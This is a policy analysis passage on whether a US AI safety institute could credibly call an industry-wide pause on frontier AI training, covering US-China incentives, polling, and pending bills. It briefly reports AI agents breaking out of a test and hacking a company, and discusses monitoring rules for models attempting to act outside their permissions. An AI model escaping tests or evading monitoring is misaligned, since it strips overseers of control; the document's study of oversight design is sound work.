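
A joint pause protects the American lead, so an American developer has more reason to support it than a Chinese one. The Chinese developer gives up four months in which it could have caught up. In exchange, the companies closest to the danger also stop, which benefits China because a disaster in California could harm people there too.

A pause would keep the Chinese developer six months behind. That would be unattractive to a developer that expects to draw level within a year, but attractive to one that fears American AI systems will soon design their own successors and pull out of reach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Evidence that self-improvement had begun in an American laboratory might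 therefore persuade a Chinese developer to stop, because the race would look both more dangerous and harder to win.

The developer would also want to know whether the Americans had really stopped, and reliable monitoring would reassure it that it wasn't stopping alone. Monitoring would also reduce its temptation to cheat, because it would gain four months by continuing only if nobody noticed. If the Americans noticed and resumed, it would gain nothing and bring back the danger.

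A rule that applies to everyone can still favor American companies. If CAISI said that nobody may release a model until its safeguards reliably block help with cyberattacks, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply by putting classifiers between the user and the model. A developer that publishes its weights couldn't comply, because users can run the model without the classifiers or, as CAISI notes, remove the model's refusals. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the rule might prevent their release, while American companies would only have to improve their classifiers.

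That wouldn't make the rule wrong, since a dangerous model is harder to contain once people have downloaded it. But a Chinese developer would want evidence that CAISI had based the rule on the danger and not on the business model of American competitors. A halt on training would be easier to defend in this respect than a halt on release, because it would affect open and closed developers in the same way.

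### If the pause comes with export controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed safety rules alongside tighter controls on chips. Just Security alleges that Chinese developers already rely on smuggled American-designed chips, data centers abroad, and the output of American models, which they use to train their own. Tighter controls could slow developers that rely on these sources.

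In theory, the controls make stopping more attractive to the Chinese developer. If they halve its pace, it gains only two months by secretly continuing, and falls eight months behind if the Americans find out and resume. But the controls also make the developer less likely to believe the finding. Washington would be asking it to stop for everyone's safety while openly trying to hold it back, and the controls might outlast the pause. If they lasted another year, the American lead would grow from six months to twelve even if the Chinese developer had kept its word.

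Suppose the developer's next run would reach the level CAISI is warning about. If the run is dangerous, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would be a loss of 100 to the developer. Each month the developer gains on the Americans is worth 2. When only American firms have to stop, the developer may treat CAISI's call as one against interest and put the chance of danger at 91 per cent, as in the earlier example. Stopping then avoids an expected loss of 9.1, while continuing gains 8, so the developer stops without being asked. If the call comes with export controls, the developer may suspect an attempt to freeze rivals and put the chance of danger at 31 per cent. Continuing in secret now gains 4, but stopping avoids an expected loss of 3.1, so the developer continues.

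These values are invented, but they illustrate how the trust Washington loses through export controls could outweigh the pressure it gains. A change to the controls themselves would be most likely to persuade the developer, for example a promise to ease them for companies that had verifiably stopped. Support from governments with no lead to protect would also help, just as Singapore's and Australia's decisions made it hard to dismiss China's grounding of the 737 MAX as trade policy.

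Controls make it safer for American developers to stop, because a rival that cheats gains less ground. American developers may therefore prefer a pause with controls, which is the version a Chinese company trusts least.

### How Europeans reacted to the June order

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order cut off European citizens' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. European officials mostly accepted that such models were dangerous, but objected to being treated as a threat themselves.

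Two days after the order, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He said the problem was not "confined to a single jurisdiction or company". Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, also reported that the Commission saw the episode as another reason to strengthen Europe's technological independence and to manage such risks under its own laws. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

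National politicians were angrier. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Jordan Bardella, his rival on the right, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for European independence in AI. But Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. She agreed with the US government about the danger and would presumably have welcomed a halt that also covered Americans.

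These reactions suggest that European governments might support a pause call from CAISI if it applied to Americans on the same terms and came with published reasons. In June Washington met neither condition. AI Frontiers described the reasoning as opaque and said that the order had revealed who held the "kill switch". It urged Europe to work with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea on common evaluations, which would let them check an American finding without relying on CAISI.

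The June reactions are only a rough guide, though, because the Europeans were complaining as customers who had lost a product. Few European companies train models near the frontier, so European governments might find it easy to support a training pause that mainly burdened American and Chinese companies.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi Jinping then visited the White House, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

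The two governments described the agreement differently. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and the channel would help to calm serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

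Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, as saying that the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" with the United States should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept CAISI, an American institute, as the sole judge of when Chinese companies must stop, however good its tests are. It could still treat CAISI's results as one source of evidence.

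Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific about the agenda. After the summit he suggested that the two sides could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from terrorists and other groups. In November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He described the incident channel as something they were still setting up.

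The exchange on testing matters more for a pause call than the other plans do. If Chinese evaluators had helped choose a test and had run it on their own models, they would understand what an alarming result meant. They might still doubt that CAISI had reported the American result honestly, but they couldn't so easily dismiss the test as an American invention.

The incident channel would do less, because it is for reporting what has already gone wrong, and a pause call is usually about what might go wrong next. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes could do the work. The channel could still give those staff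 useful practice in asking their counterparts what had happened and checking the answers.

Neither government's public account of the agreement mentions a pause. McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A pause call would make that information harder to protect, because to convince Chinese developers, CAISI would have to tell them a lot about what the best American model can do. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

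## Whether the public would believe the institute

A binding halt on American companies would also need political support to last, and most voters will never see a test result from a frontier model. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2025 and 2026, but they almost never asked about CAISI by name and apparently never asked about a call from CAISI for a pause. The closest questions were about who should test models, whether development should slow down, and who should decide when the government and a company disagree.

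### Whom people want as the judge

Gallup asked American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 who should conduct safety tests before companies release AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the companies themselves. People could evidently choose more than one, so many who wanted independent experts may also have accepted government testers.

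In March and April 2025, RAND, a research organization, asked 2,000 adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and allowed only one answer. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who did choose an institution, more than half preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and industry, to the US government or private firms alone. Respondents also cared about competition, and 37 per cent rated American leadership in AI ten out of ten for importance. The result is only a rough guide to CAISI's standing, because operating a model is a different job from judging one.

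Companies do badly in all these surveys. In one that Anthropic ran in 2026, 43 per cent of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and 15 per cent trusted AI companies, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Anthropic has a stake in the results, but it had no obvious reason to want companies to score lower than experts.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of a pause call, though an unplanned one. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while the government and Anthropic were still in dispute over Fable 5. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. When asked more generally who should have the final say in such disputes, 49 per cent chose the government,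 15 per cent chose the companies, and 35 per cent weren't sure.

Among survey respondents with an opinion, the government led by about two to one, but most respondents had no opinion, even though the dispute had been in the news for a week. The survey didn't offer independent experts as an answer. In June, "the government" meant the White House and the Commerce Secretary, since CAISI had said nothing publicly about the model.

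### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. *AI Toplines* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It described a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research showed they would be safe. Most respondents preferred the ban to no regulation, but respondents rejected it by three to one when the alternative was compulsory safety measures.

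The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| What the pollster asked | Survey | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules? | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 80% | 9% |
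| Support an immediate pause until developers prove safety? | Future of Life Institute | Just under two-thirds | Not given |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban, or compulsory safety measures? | AI Policy Institute | 21% | 66% |
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 8% |
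| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 55% | 13% |

The 82 per cent is the most relevant figure, because a pause call also asks developers to wait until they meet a condition. It is also the least reliable, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the pollster offers nothing to weigh it against. This statement didn't mention any drawbacks or say who would decide whether the condition had been met. If CAISI called for a halt, the affected companies could offer stronger safeguards instead, and the fourth line of the table suggests that many voters would find that offer attractive.

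CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted AI development to stop completely and that most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, though, 73 per cent said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent said the opposite. Someone can hold both views, but they would conflict if a pause bound American companies while China carried on, a case none of these polls covered.

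The polls taken after the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, look much like the earlier ones. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held that view. An AP-NORC poll in late September found 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls aren't quite comparable, since 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost nobody in the later poll was, but there is no sign of a jump.

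### Republicans, Democrats and whoever is in office

Supporters of both parties largely agree that the government should have power over dangerous models. In the June survey, 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans would let it block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). About half of each group would give the government the final say over companies.

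Democrats and Republicans disagree more about whether to trust the people who hold that power, and the disagreement seems to depend on who won the last election. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) measured trust in federal agencies in general. In 2024, under President Biden, 72 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in them. In 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 41 per cent for Democrats and 49 per cent for Republicans. The agencies had changed too, so some of this may be a response to what they did. But a 31-point fall in one party and a 23-point rise in the other are hard to explain unless people were judging the agencies largely by who was in charge.

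Democrats and Republicans may also be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought it was. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports figures of 76 and 54 per cent from the AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so some of the increase in the gap may not be real. Trump's opposition to slowing AI development could explain some of the rest.

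If CAISI called for a pause under Trump, Republicans would be more inclined than Democrats to trust the agency but less inclined to support a slowdown. Because the call would contradict the President's own position, it might persuade some Democrats that the evidence was serious. The same call under a Democratic president would lack that advantage, and Republicans who would have accepted it from Trump's Commerce Department might dismiss it.

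### Distrusting the government without doubting the finding

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that 44 per cent of the 3,605 American adults surveyed in March 2025 trusted their country to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 47 per cent did not. The 47 per cent wouldn't necessarily disbelieve CAISI. They might think that officials don't understand AI, do whatever the industry wants, or want control of AI themselves. The first and third beliefs are reasons to doubt a call for a pause, but the second is a reason to take one seriously, because officials thought to serve the industry would be acting against its interests.

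Pew's and Verasight's results together suggest that many people who would give the government power over AI don't clearly trust it to use that power well. If 81 per cent would let the federal government block a risky AI system and only 44 per cent trust it to regulate AI well, at least 37 per cent are in this group. The surveys were 15 months apart and used different samples, so the exact figure means little, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

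Pew also surveyed 28,333 people in 24 other countries between January and April 2025. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. A median of 48 per cent did not trust the United States (Pew Research Center, 2025). People's answers closely followed their general opinion of each power. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people view China more favorably than the United States, they also trusted China more on AI. Few respondents can have been comparing the American and Chinese records on model testing. A foreign government that joined an American pause might have to defend its decision to voters who dislike the United States for reasons unrelated to AI.

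### Fear of silence and fear of exaggeration

Americans who distrust CAISI could worry that it will keep quiet about a dangerous model to protect American industry. They could instead worry that it will exaggerate a danger so that the government can gain control over AI or help favored companies.

CAISI's duty to industry, the halt on its reports and its informal reporting to the White House all add to the first worry. The Associated Press also reports that Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September, and that his administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply.

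Surveys suggest that this is the more common worry, though their questions are about government in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties. In all 50 states, more people fear that regulation will be too weak than too strict, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, which draws on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

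The second worry, that the public would not believe the institute, comes mainly from the actions of other parts of the government, above all the June order against Anthropic and the Pentagon's unlawful retaliation against the company. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that after the order, critics called the government's testing program voluntary in name only. The Center for AI Safety relayed a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks. A suspicious voter could conclude that the government wants to keep such models for itself.

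Fewer people seem to worry that CAISI would exaggerate dangers than that it would stay silent about them. In Verasight's survey, 19 per cent opposed giving the government the power to block a release. After the AI Policy Institute told voters that critics thought government testing might give officials too much influence over companies and slow American AI, 23 per cent opposed the testing. But this minority matters more when CAISI calls for a pause, because they will discount its warnings, whereas people who fear silence will discount only its reassurances.

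The companies' own proposals could enlarge the second group. When Verasight asked why AI companies were proposing regulation of their industry, 43 per cent of respondents said the proposals were designed primarily to benefit the companies, by favoring established firms and blocking competition, while only 9 per cent said they were meant primarily to protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for limits on development. If CAISI called a pause on similar terms, many voters might see it as a favor to the leading companies, even if CAISI had reached its conclusion independently.

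Some ways of easing one worry would make the other worse. If CAISI moved closer to the White House, it might overrule a powerful company more easily, but people who fear government control would trust it less. If it left testing to auditors hired by the companies, those people might worry less, but people who fear silence would have a new complaint.

### Whether visible independence and published evidence help

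People say they want independent testing and published results. In Gallup's survey, support for independent experts as testers was 24 percentage points higher than support for the government. In Verasight's, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before deployment. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside and share the data with the public. Anyone can understand the damage to a crashed car, but people reading a table of benchmark scores have to trust whoever chose the benchmarks.

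But a preference for independent experts doesn't show how many more people would believe a finding if independent experts made it. Official statistics give reason for caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long worked at a distance from politicians and publishes its methods, but publishing them didn't prevent a fall in trust. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who trust federal information on jobs and unemployment fell from 25 per cent in 2024 to 15 per cent in 2026. Trump's dismissal of the bureau's commissioner in August 2025, after a weak jobs report, may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because trust in federal information on health care also fell by ten points, from 26 per cent to 16.

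Scientists outside government might face the same problem. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. An independent panel that endorsed a call for a pause might therefore persuade one party more than the other.

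None of these surveys measured the effect of independence, because none compared responses to the same finding from a more and a less independent body. Verasight ran a similar experiment on another subject. It described a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of its sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it.

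A pollster could test a call for a pause in the same way. Three groups would read the same finding about an American model, attributed to CAISI for one group, the White House for another and independent experts for the third. Half of each group would also see the test results. With about 1,000 people reading each version, a five-point difference would usually be enough to rule out chance.

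## Designs that could make a pause call credible

CAISI could take a few steps on its own to make a pause call easier to believe, such as listing the models it has tested. Most of the stronger remedies need a law, because a Commerce Secretary could reverse anything less. Congress had several relevant bills before it in 2026 but had apparently passed none by early December.

### The bills in Congress

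On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The text offered for the vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the center measure AI risks and support activities to ensure "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. The bill has no section on the center's independence. The closest provision is a clause headed "Integrity", which puts the center's publications through NIST's internal review.

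The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, had already released a much broader draft with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts American leadership first among CAISI's purposes. It relies for independence on outside auditors, called independent verification organizations. Cybersecurity Dive explains that CAISI would license these auditors, large developers would have to hire them, and they would report to CAISI.

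In July, Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him saying it would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI".

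Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session opens on 3 January will lapse. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's bill, which would give CAISI $100 million a year, before the new session. The FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan is rewriting it to add audits of recursive self-improvement and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto, so they will need Republican votes.

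### Moving the promotional duties elsewhere

Congress could assign CAISI's duties toward industry to another body and leave the evaluators where they are. Critics could then no longer cite those duties against CAISI's findings. One candidate is the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, which already argues with foreign governments about rules that hurt American companies.

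The committee's bill would partly solve the problem. It leaves out Lutnick's duties to guard against foreign regulation and to ensure US dominance of standards, but the phrase "continued leadership" is broad enough for a later secretary to restore both. The Great American AI Act would make the problem harder to fix, because it would write into law a duty to ensure US leadership of international standards.

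Congress could also move the center. The committee's bill allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study this. The study would cover only two options, transferring the center to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department, and the center would still answer to the Secretary under both.

Moving the competitiveness duties out of the institute would sacrifice some expertise, because American negotiators need people who understand the tests. After the offshore drilling agencies were split, staff who depended on each other kept working together. That case also showed that a cabinet secretary can reverse a split.

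### Protecting the director from dismissal

The White House removed one CAISI director within a week. Congress could give the director a fixed term, as the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted for the head of offshore safety, and allow dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. The 2026 bills contain nothing similar. The committee's bill requires only that the Secretary appoint someone qualified, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary.

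The courts might not uphold such protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the President's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, among the decisions that have constrained agencies' independence, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by independent agencies will be "significantly eroded". A director who only measures and publishes has less executive power than a commissioner who enforces the law, so her protection from dismissal might be easier to defend.

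A fixed term can also protect a bad director, or one whom a departing president chose for loyalty. Congress could instead require the President to send it written reasons before dismissing the director. Inspectors general have that protection, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice.

### Publishing results on a set date

Listeners can learn little from CAISI's silence while its superiors can hold back reports. A law could require CAISI to publish its main finding within, say, 30 days of completing an evaluation and send the sensitive details to Congress in a classified annex. Any official who delayed publication would have to sign a public notice explaining why. Listeners could then treat silence as evidence that CAISI had found nothing alarming.

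Under the heading "Optional publication", the committee's bill lets the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This at least gives the decision to the director rather than the White House, but a director whom the White House can dismiss may follow its wishes.

If a company gave the center information, the bill would also bar any government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. A developer that lent CAISI a dangerous model could then argue that Commerce couldn't rely on CAISI's findings to halt the model. Commerce could answer that test results are CAISI's own information, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

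Developers may share less with an evaluator that must publish its findings, so compulsory publication might also require compulsory access. Representative Josh Gottheimer's November bill would give the NSA such access. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. A publication law should set the opposite default, so that findings are published if officials do nothing.

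### Fixing the threshold before the test

If CAISI chose a danger threshold after seeing the results, companies could suspect it of setting the threshold to penalize a rival or protect a friend. It could avoid this by publishing the test, the number of attempts, the passing score and the consequence of failing before testing any models.

A rule might require developers to stop if their monitoring misses too many of a model's attempts to act outside its permissions. The reliability of such a rule depends heavily on the number of attempts. With ten attempts and a halt at three misses, monitoring that misses 10 per cent of attempts on average has a 7 per cent chance of triggering a halt, and monitoring that misses 30 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of passing. With 100 attempts and a halt at 20 misses, both chances fall below 1 per cent.

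None of the bills sets a line like this. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has each large developer identify its own risk thresholds, so two companies could reach the same capability and only one would cross its threshold. It also defines risk mitigation as "acceptable" if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who counts American leadership as a benefit will accept more danger under that definition than someone who doesn't. OpenAI's plan for common thresholds is closer to what a pause call needs.

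If CAISI publishes a test, developers can train their models to pass it. CAISI could instead keep the tasks secret and publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When CAISI later released the tasks, outsiders could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that they were the originals. A fixed test can still miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so CAISI would also need an emergency procedure, and critics would watch closely how often CAISI used it.

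### Using the same tests for American and foreign models

CAISI could make its reports less lopsided by running the same tests on every leading model and publishing the results together in one format.

The committee's bill would help make a pause call credible because it covers models from both the United States and foreign adversaries, as well as security flaws in any AI system. The Great American AI Act also covers both groups of models, but its duty to look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign activities" applies only to competitors' systems.

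CAISI can't test American and Chinese models in entirely the same way. It can test unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, but the committee's bill would bar companies located in adversary countries from signing them. CAISI would have to test Chinese models after their release, or not at all if the developer kept the weights private. It could at least report two scores for each model, one with no outer safeguards and one for the model as customers get it. That would double the number of tests, and American companies would see their failures reported beside those of Chinese companies.

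### Separating the finding from the order

An evaluator who must also order a halt has a reason to soften her findings, because she will be blamed for the consequences. People may also suspect that an agency that wants a halt is looking for evidence to justify one. The FRONTIER Act would make different people responsible for evaluating and for ordering a halt.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the procedure for suspending a model. If an outside verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 and can be renewed only on a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand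 a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

These terms would have fixed much of what went wrong in June 2026, when Anthropic received an order with no reasons and no condition for ending it. The act would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

It would still fall short of an industry-wide pause. The Secretary needs a finding about each model, so one company's result wouldn't let him stop the others. The requirement that a risk be *imminent* is also hard to meet. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report some incidents that had harmed nobody, such as losing control of a model, but an order requires a present or impending risk of at least a billion dollars in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Finally, the Secretary leads a department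 whose mission is economic growth, and the summary mentions no requirement that he explain why he ignored a referral.

Other bills assign powers differently. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order shutdowns, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Republican ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, but the board could not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

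Separation takes time and staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill gives its new office a long list of duties, from licensing verifiers to reviewing confidential incident reports, but does little to establish the office.

### Confirmation from outside

A second evaluator with the same access to unreleased models as CAISI would make a pause call much more persuasive. The Chinese listener in the earlier example suspects CAISI of wanting to freeze rivals, and puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 31 per cent after CAISI calls for a pause. That figure rises to 80 per cent if a neutral institute tests the model separately and also calls for a pause, but stays at 31 per cent if the institute only repeats what CAISI told it.

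In a September memo on who chooses the second evaluator, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan science policy group, objects that safety claims depend on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This describes commercial auditing well but overlooks CAISI and UK AISI. The federation wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that no company picks its own. The plan's weak point is that developers would pay through an opt-in fee, so one that expects a bad result can stay out.

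The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers but leaves each to hire its own verifier. However, the Under Secretary must determine that a verifier is independent of the AI industry, and can revoke its license if models it has approved prove inadequately protected. A verifier would keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer then ignored, so verifiers would have a reason to report problems. The GAO would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

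Designs that rely on independent assessors may struggle to make a pause call credible. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of today's assessors as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Some in the industry also object to the audits, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft bill's "aggressive auditing regime".

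A foreign institute wouldn't depend on American companies for money. The committee's bill would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. Under this provision, UK AISI could confirm an American finding, but a Chinese institute couldn't. Singapore's institute might persuade Beijing more easily than Britain's. Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak, and a developer may refuse to give a foreign government its best model.

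### The case for keeping the mandates together

The 29–0 vote is the best practical argument for keeping CAISI's duties together. Republicans who would oppose an AI safety regulator voted for a center that also supports American leadership. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* praises American investments that "dwarf the Chinese market". Such support can also bring funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorizes $20 million a year, that Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, and that Babin also favored more than $20 million.

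Companies lend their models voluntarily, and they are more likely to lend them to an agency that helps them. An agency with national security duties can also learn what attackers are doing. The committee's bill provides for classified evaluations, includes the director in White House discussions of AI policy, and lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A separate body might have fewer conflicting duties but know less, and officials could ignore it, as the FAA ignored the NTSB's advice on cargo fires.

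Without a duty to industry, CAISI would probably call for more of the pauses it should. But its calls could also be less persuasive, because they would no longer go against its own interest.

Some advocates present safety as a form of competitiveness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI, still inside Commerce, and argues that preventing a catastrophe would spare the AI industry the kind of damage that Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. The larger center would advise the President directly in emergencies and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, according to IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

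The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would tie evaluation even more closely to industrial policy. The government would fund the laboratory and an outside organization would run it, so it could pay researchers more than federal rules allow. New PhDs in the industry often earn twice the usual government cap. The full version might resemble an existing institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centers of this type have taken about 18 months to set up.

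The proposal describes the laboratory as "independent of commercial interests", with a mission "anchored in national competitiveness and public service". It would be independent of companies but not of the Commerce Department's commercial aims. Its staff would support exports and also judge which models might warrant export controls. Its measurements would probably be excellent, but a foreign government would have even more reason to question a pause call based on them.

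The case for combined mandates is strong on funding and access, but weaker on whether CAISI needs all its current duties. The committee voted unanimously for a text without the duties on foreign regulation and dominance of standards, so bipartisan support doesn't seem to depend on them. But the members were voting for a center with no power to stop anyone, and they might stop supporting it after its first pause call.

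### One model in January

In a hypothetical case, CAISI and the American developers agree in December 2026 on the monitoring rule described above. If a developer's monitoring misses 20 or more of 100 attempts by a model to act outside its permissions, all developers should stop training more capable models until that monitoring passes a fresh version of the test. On 11 January, a developer's monitoring misses 31 of 100 attempts by an unreleased American model that is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival.

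Under CAISI's current structure, the evaluators report this to the acting director, who also runs NIST, and he informs the Commerce Department and the White House. Someone at either may call the developer's chief executive that evening, and the company may well stop. That would be faster than any procedure in the bills.

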